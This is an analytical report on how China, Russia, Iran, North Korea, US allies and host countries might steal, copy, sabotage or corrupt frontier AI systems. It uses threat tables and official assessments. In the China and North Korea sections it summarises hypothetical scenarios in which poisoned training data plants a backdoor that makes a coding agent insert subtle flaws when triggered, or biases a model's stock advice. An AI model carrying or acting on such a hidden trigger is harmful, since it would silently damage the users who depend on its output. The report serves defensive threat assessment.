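The next table applies the main steps to two imaginary states in peacetime. State A has an excellent intelligence service and plenty of chips. State B has few chips, but its missiles can reach the data centres. The figures are again invented, and each loss is a single number to keep the arithmetic simple.

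| Attack | Chance per year | Loss, in billions of dollars | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A steals the weights | 2% to 20% | 100 | 2 to 20 |
| State B steals the weights | 0.5% to 3% | 30 | 0.15 to 0.9 |
| State A destroys data centres | 0.1% to 1% | 400 | 0.4 to 4 |
| State B destroys data centres | 1% to 10% | 200 | 2 to 20 |

State A is clearly the greater threat to the weights, since its lowest figure is above State B's highest. State B is probably the greater threat to the data centres, but the ranges overlap between 2 and 4, so better evidence could reverse the order.

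Together, the two attacks cause losses of between 2.4 and 24 a year for State A and between about 2.2 and 21 for State B. The two states would therefore rank nearly equal on a single list of adversaries. That list wouldn't show a defender that limits on outgoing data help mainly against State A, while missile defences and spare computing in another region help mainly against State B.

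## How do the main state adversaries compare?

China is the state most likely to steal or copy a frontier model, and Russia is the most likely to disrupt or deceive an AI system without starting a war. Iran has already struck data centres. North Korea mainly wants money, but it places workers in foreign companies under false names and could get into an AI developer the same way. The four states therefore rank differently depending on the threat.

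### What the official assessments cover

The US intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026 calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks and Russia a persistent, advanced one (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). It considers Iran effective mostly against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, such as Albania, and calls North Korea's hacking programme sophisticated and agile. The gap between China and Russia may be small, since Gabbard (2026), presenting the assessment to the Senate as director of national intelligence, named them together as the most persistent and active threats.

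Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also puts China first. Its November 2026 review describes China as the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to Britain and Russia as the most audacious, according to *Британська розвідка назвала Росію та Китай головними кіберзагрозами*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Новини.LIVE. This wording ranks the two countries, unlike the NCSC's wording a year earlier, which The Independent reported as "highly sophisticated and capable" for China and "capable and irresponsible" for Russia.

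The two governments differ more about North Korea and about how China builds its AI. The American assessment covers North Korea at length. But when the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, listed the hostile states targeting Britain's essential services in June, his examples were Russia, China and Iran, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. North Korea's absence may only reflect whom it attacks. The Americans attribute China's progress in AI to talent, large datasets, government money and foreign partnerships. The NCSC adds that China hacks to obtain large amounts of data, which help train its models. Both accounts could be true, but the NCSC's claim is harder for outsiders to check.

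Incident counts don't show how the state adversaries rank. Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in a year, and that it believed about 75% were linked to states, but those figures aren't broken down by state. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reviewed nearly 4,900 incidents for its 2025 threat report and found that 77% were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. Very few of these attacks disrupted a service, but activists launched most of them, so a ranking by number of incidents would put activists above every intelligence service.

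Critics say the American assessment is too mild. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, from a British think tank, points out that the American assessment never mentions the use of AI for disinformation or the two best-known Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The American assessment does, however, describe China gaining access to American infrastructure for use in a conflict. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan.

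A larger gap for anyone who wants to protect an AI system is that this edition's chapters on AI and cyber don't discuss the theft of model weights, distillation or backdoors. AI is far more prominent than in the previous two editions (Defense One, 2026), but these chapters treat it as something states compete over and use in war. The official rankings compare hackers in general, so applying them to AI requires asking what each state would want from an AI system.

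### China

The US agencies say China aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030 and to depend less on American chips and AI. Its home-grown chips still lag, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, so a secret technique that reduces the computing power AI needs might be worth more to China than a single stolen model.

China also has more ways to break into systems than the other three. In December 2025 Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese technology companies for hacking. One of them, i-Soon, had attacked more than 80 government and private computer systems in various countries. Contractors like this add to what China's own intelligence services can do. According to The Straits Times, the security company CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that hackers linked to China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology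 companies over the past year. That finding is more relevant to who might steal from an AI developer than a ranking of threats to a whole country, though CrowdStrike sells protection against such hackers.

China might also prefer to corrupt a model that many of its rivals use. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional case set in 2028, in which Chinese spies learn how an American company filters its training data. They flood public code repositories with poisoned material that the filters won't catch. The company's coding agent starts to write subtle flaws, but only when it detects signs that the software is American. The company discovers this after nine months, and by then nobody can tell which of the new code is safe.

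A spy might want to corrupt a coding agent because it could weaken the software of a thousand companies that the spy would otherwise have to break into one by one. But nobody has shown that the attack would work on a frontier model. Chinese programmers also use American models, so a badly chosen trigger would damage software in China.

China appears more restrained about sabotage than about theft. The US agencies say Beijing values a stable economic relationship with Washington and will reduce tension when that gives it time to grow stronger. Switching off an American data centre in peacetime would endanger that relationship and reveal access that China might need in a war. Quietly copying a file is much less likely to do either.

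### Russia

Russia is more willing to cause damage. Horne said Russia deliberately runs cyber campaigns that stay below the level of armed conflict, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*. Britain and EU countries blame Centre 16, a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, for an attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025. If it had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost electricity. In July 2026 the NCSC and 18 international partners warned that Centre 16 was using flaws in routers to get into critical infrastructure networks.

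These operations matter to AI because data centres need power from the grid. But the Polish attack failed, and a well-prepared data centre has backup generators, so they are better evidence of Russia's willingness to attack than of its ability to disrupt AI.

Russia seems to have less reason than China to steal a model. The NCSC has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain freely available models for intelligence work instead of building their own. A stolen frontier model would still be better than those models, especially at hacking. But Russia's AI industry is smaller, so it would have more trouble than China using the stolen model to build the next one.

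Russia has the most practice at deception. The Pravda network has filled the web with pro-Kremlin material that some chatbots repeat, although nobody has proved that the Russian government runs it. The US agencies say that Russia and Ukraine now develop measures and countermeasures against each other's uncrewed weapons within weeks. This experience should help Russia's army fool a targeting model. It also suggests that Russia might prefer a disguise it can change every month to a backdoor that takes years to plant.

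### Iran

Iran is the only one of the four known to have disabled commercial data centres by force. Its hackers have a weaker record. During its 12-day war with Israel in 2025, Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks and to retaliate with its own.

In March 2026, a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of data. The US assessment repeats the claim without confirming it. If the claim is true, the group took 25 times as much data as a two-terabyte model contains. It might still be unable to steal a model's weights, because an AI developer has more reason to limit outgoing data. The erasure may be more relevant, since a developer that kept its models and backups on one network could lose both in a similar attack.

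Iran has less use for a stolen frontier model than China does, and sanctions probably make it hard to get enough chips to exploit one. It has a much stronger motive to sabotage or deceive the AI that helps American forces choose targets in Iran, but there is no public evidence that it can. Iran's intelligence service has also lost leaders and equipment in a war, so it has more urgent things to do than spend years recruiting someone inside a software company.

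Destroying computing takes less skill. On 18 March, Gabbard told senators that Iran's conventional ability to project military power had largely been destroyed. Six days later, drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again. A badly weakened state can still threaten a data centre if it has cheap drones and the building is close enough. The US agencies also expect Iran's proxies to keep attacking American interests, though their hackers are probably less skilled than Iran's own.

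Fear of retaliation restrains Iran less once it is under attack. Its restraint in peacetime is harder to judge, since Iran had not struck a hyperscale data centre before the war.

### North Korea

North Korea steals to pay for its government and its weapons. The US agencies estimate that its cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year, and Gabbard said it probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone. The NCSC had already said in 2024 that North Korean hackers' main aims were raising revenue and collecting intelligence.

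AI developers should worry most about attackers getting hired. North Korean computer workers use false credentials to get jobs at foreign companies. The U.S. Intelligence Community warns that this growing use of insiders threatens even targets with stronger defences. RAND gave OC4 attackers a middling score for getting a candidate hired at an AI developer, but North Korea can apply to many employers, so even a small chance per application may be enough to get someone hired.

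A junior programmer working from home couldn't download a frontier model from a developer that requires two people to approve access. But he might read internal code, sit in on meetings about unpublished techniques, or learn which colleagues have more access than he does.

North Korea could try to make money from this access by ransoming or selling stolen weights. It could also trick AI agents that handle payments. This is speculation, because there is no public case of North Korea doing any of it to a frontier developer. North Korea also steals secrets that fill gaps in its weapons programmes, so it might value a model that is good at weapons design regardless of the model's market price.

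Corrupting a model looks less profitable. Banerjee and Aarne consider a scheme in which an attacker makes an AI system too optimistic about certain shares, buys them, and waits for investors who use the system to push up the price. Ordinary theft is easier, because the attacker couldn't predict how far investors would follow the advice and would have to hide the trades from regulators. Banerjee and Aarne do think North Korea would have a strong incentive to plant a backdoor if the US government came to rely on AI agents for its daily work, but the motive would be strategic rather than financial.

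North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so further economic punishment has limited effect. Military deterrence works better. The US agencies expect American and allied forces to keep deterring the country, which makes a missile strike on a data centre much less likely than another theft.

### Attack by attack

The table compares the four states for each type of attack on American or allied AI systems, outside a major war. "Leading" means the most serious threat of the four, followed by "serious", "limited" and "slight". The ratings don't rank the types of attack by harm, so they are only comparable within a row. Confidence in each rating is in brackets.

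| Attack | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | Leading: most ways in and most able to use them (moderate) | Serious: skilled spies, but free models meet some needs (low) | Slight: weaker hackers and more urgent priorities (moderate) | Limited: can place insiders but probably lacks chips (low) |
| Stealing ideas | Leading: its developers could use them quickly (moderate) | Limited: smaller AI industry to use them (low) | Slight: little capacity to use them (moderate) | Limited: hired workers might see them (low) |
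| Copying through the interface | Leading: its companies do this on a huge scale (high) | Limited: able to, but no large campaign is known (low) | Slight: no large campaign is known (low) | Slight: less direct way to make money (low) |
| Corrupting a model | Serious: patient, with access to suppliers (low) | Serious: skilled and willing to sabotage (low) | Limited: strong motive, doubtful skill (low) | Limited: possible insiders, little profit (low) |
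| Deceiving a system in use | Serious: strong reason to prepare for war (low) | Leading: practice online and in Ukraine (moderate) | Limited: strong motive, no known success (low) | Slight: no known effort (low) |
| Disabling computing by hacking or sabotage | Serious: prepares access but has reason to save it (moderate) | Leading: blamed for an attack on a power grid (moderate) | Limited: does best against weak defences (moderate) | Limited: ransomware could do it (low) |
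| Destroying computing by force | Slight: would risk a major war (moderate) | Slight: would risk a major war (moderate) | Leading: has done it in wartime (high) | Slight: deterred by allied forces (moderate) |
| Stealing or extorting money | Limited: mostly commercial gain for companies (moderate) | Limited: mainly a matter for criminals (low) | Slight: other aims matter more (low) | Leading: theft funds the state (moderate) |

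Every state other than China leads in at least one kind of attack in which China does not. No state leads in corrupting models because there are no confirmed cases to compare, so the placings in that row are based on what each state could do and might want.

Public evidence is strongest for ranking Iran first in physical destruction. Amazon confirmed the damage, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes. Public records also show that Chinese companies distil American models, though the very large totals are based on claims by Anthropic and US agencies. The table lists this distillation under China, which does not imply that Beijing ordered it.

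The evidence that Russia leads in deception comes partly from websites that anyone can read. The case that it leads in sabotage relies more on what governments say, because outsiders can't check most of the evidence that the FSB attacked Poland's grid. Outsiders also can't check much of what governments say about Chinese hacking. They can partly check claims about North Korea's thefts, because cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record. Investigators outside government can follow the money, but they need more evidence to connect it to Pyongyang.

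Jamie Collier, an analyst at Google, said state adversaries are hard to compare because those that target Britain have very different strategic goals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. Scoring them on a single scale would require judging how many stolen secrets are as bad as one power cut.

The four can also help one another, although the table treats them as separate attackers. A state that stole a model's weights could easily copy them for another. The US agencies describe cooperation among the four as limited and mostly between two at a time, and think the phrase "adversary alignment" exaggerates it. China would also have reason not to share, because each extra copy would make the theft easier to discover and give away its advantage. Still, Russia and North Korea have traded weapons and troops, so a defender shouldn't assume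 that a stolen model would stay with the state that took it.

### How war changes the order

A war over Taiwan would probably make China the greatest threat to AI computing as well as to AI secrets. The US agencies don't think China's leaders currently plan to invade in 2027 and believe they would prefer to take control of the island without force. If there were a war and the United States intervened, the agencies expect Chinese cyberattacks to cause significant but recoverable disruption to American transport. That forecast doesn't mention data centres, but China would have good reason to attack them too if the American military depended on AI.

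China could also do great damage without attacking data centres abroad. Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and the agencies warn that a conflict there could cut off American access to them even if the United States stayed out. Existing data centres would keep running, so chatbots and targeting software wouldn't stop immediately. But developers couldn't expand or replace worn-out chips, so the effect would grow each month.

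The likeliest attacker therefore depends on the situation as well as on the type of attack.

| Situation | Likeliest to steal a model | Likeliest to disable computing | Likeliest to try to deceive military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major war | China | Russia | Russia |
| War between the US and Iran | China | Iran | Iran |
| War between the US and China over Taiwan | China | China | China |
| War between NATO and Russia | China | Russia | Russia |

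These rankings are judgements about who is most likely to try, and some are better supported than others. Iran's strikes in 2026 are direct evidence for one cell. The Taiwan row forecasts a war that hasn't happened, between countries whose most secret tools outsiders haven't seen. China ranks first for theft throughout because it would still want better AI during a foreign war, and the war might distract the people guarding that AI.

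### The view from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing would rank the United States first among state adversaries. It probably has the world's strongest offensive hackers, and its past operations include Stuxnet and the secret ownership of Crypto AG. Chinese agencies have also accused it of attacks on China.

In 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese security company 360 accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. They listed 41 tools and said some matched NSA tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. The match is fairly good evidence of where the tools came from, but weaker evidence of who used them, because others could have copied the leaked ones. The investigators also said the timing of the attacks fitted an American working day, but a careful impostor could imitate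 that schedule.

In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security also accused the NSA of breaking into the phones of staff at the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and later using 42 tools against the centre's network. The claim is quite plausible, since penetrating foreign networks is part of the NSA's job. Chinese investigators published a technical account, but outsiders can't examine the original records, which is often also true of American accusations against China.

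Neither case was an attack on an AI system. The closest public accusation came after DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025. According to OODA Loop's *It Didn’t Take Long*, attackers flooded the company's service with traffic and then tried to guess users' logins. China blamed American hackers but did not accuse the US government. A modest criminal group can flood a popular website, so the method is very weak evidence of who was responsible.

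China denies that it is the aggressor. After the NCSC published its 2026 review, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times ran a reply, *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026). In it, Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy said that Western countries were the ones turning advanced AI into a weapon. The article cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help the agency use the Mythos model for offensive hacking.

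If that report is right, it weakens any suggestion that only hostile states use AI to attack. It also gives Chinese intelligence another reason to target Anthropic, since a foreign service will probably see a company that helps the NSA hack as part of the NSA's operations. Both governments spy and describe their own work as defence, but American hacking doesn't make the evidence of Chinese hacking false.

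The United States would have different aims in attacking a Chinese AI system. It has little need to steal weights, because its models are generally ahead and Chinese developers publish many of theirs. It has more reason to find out how fast China is progressing, what China's military can do with AI, and how to disable that AI in a war. Some American strategists have openly proposed sabotaging a rival that comes too close to superintelligence. For China, the United States could therefore be the most dangerous saboteur.

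### Friendly spies and host countries

The usual list of state adversaries leaves out many capable states, as older rankings of national cyber power show. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London compared 15 countries on seven measures, including intelligence, offensive capability, government strategy and resilience. It put only the United States in the top tier. China and Russia were in the second tier with Australia, Britain, Canada, France and Israel, and Iran and North Korea were in the third.

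Harvard's Belfer Center ranked 30 countries in 2022, based on both their capabilities and what their governments wanted to achieve. The United States came first, China second, Russia third and Iran tenth, while North Korea was outside the top ten. This is a historical comparison of broad national power, so a country can rise in it by defending its own networks well or shaping international rules, neither of which would help it steal a model. Despite North Korea's lower rank, a company that hired one of its agents could still be in danger.

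France and Israel are friendly to the United States, but allies also collect commercial secrets. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary and head of the CIA, said in 2014 that the French were the most capable at stealing technology after the Chinese, though this is one person's judgement and it is old. There is no confirmed public case of an ally stealing a frontier model's weights. An ally might still want an American training technique for its own AI companies, and American security staff may watch its engineers less closely than China's.

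US allies have more to lose than adversaries if they are caught stealing a model. A government that relies on the United States for weapons and intelligence would risk both for a model that may be out of date within a year, and it can often buy access instead. This makes theft by allies less likely, but it would become more likely if the United States started to keep its best models for itself.

A country that hosts a data centre has a different advantage, because the chips are already on its territory. Its police can enter the building, its courts can demand data, and its government controls work permits, power and road access, so it may not need hackers. RAND counted pressuring an organisation and armed entry among the ways to reach model weights, and a host government can attempt either more easily than a distant enemy.

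The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case because of the size of the AI campus planned there. It is a close American partner with a strong financial reason to be a trustworthy host. But the U.S. Intelligence Community also lists it, along with Egypt, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey, among regional powers that use weapons shipments, proxy forces or their own armies to undermine rivals or influence nearby wars. An American developer should therefore consider what would happen if the Emirati government wanted something Washington opposed.

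If the host country openly seized the weights, it would probably lose the partnership and its supply of new chips. Covert access is harder to deter. A developer could keep its newest models out of the country and serve local customers with older ones, or run the newest models on hardware that encrypts the weights. It would still depend on the host country for electricity.
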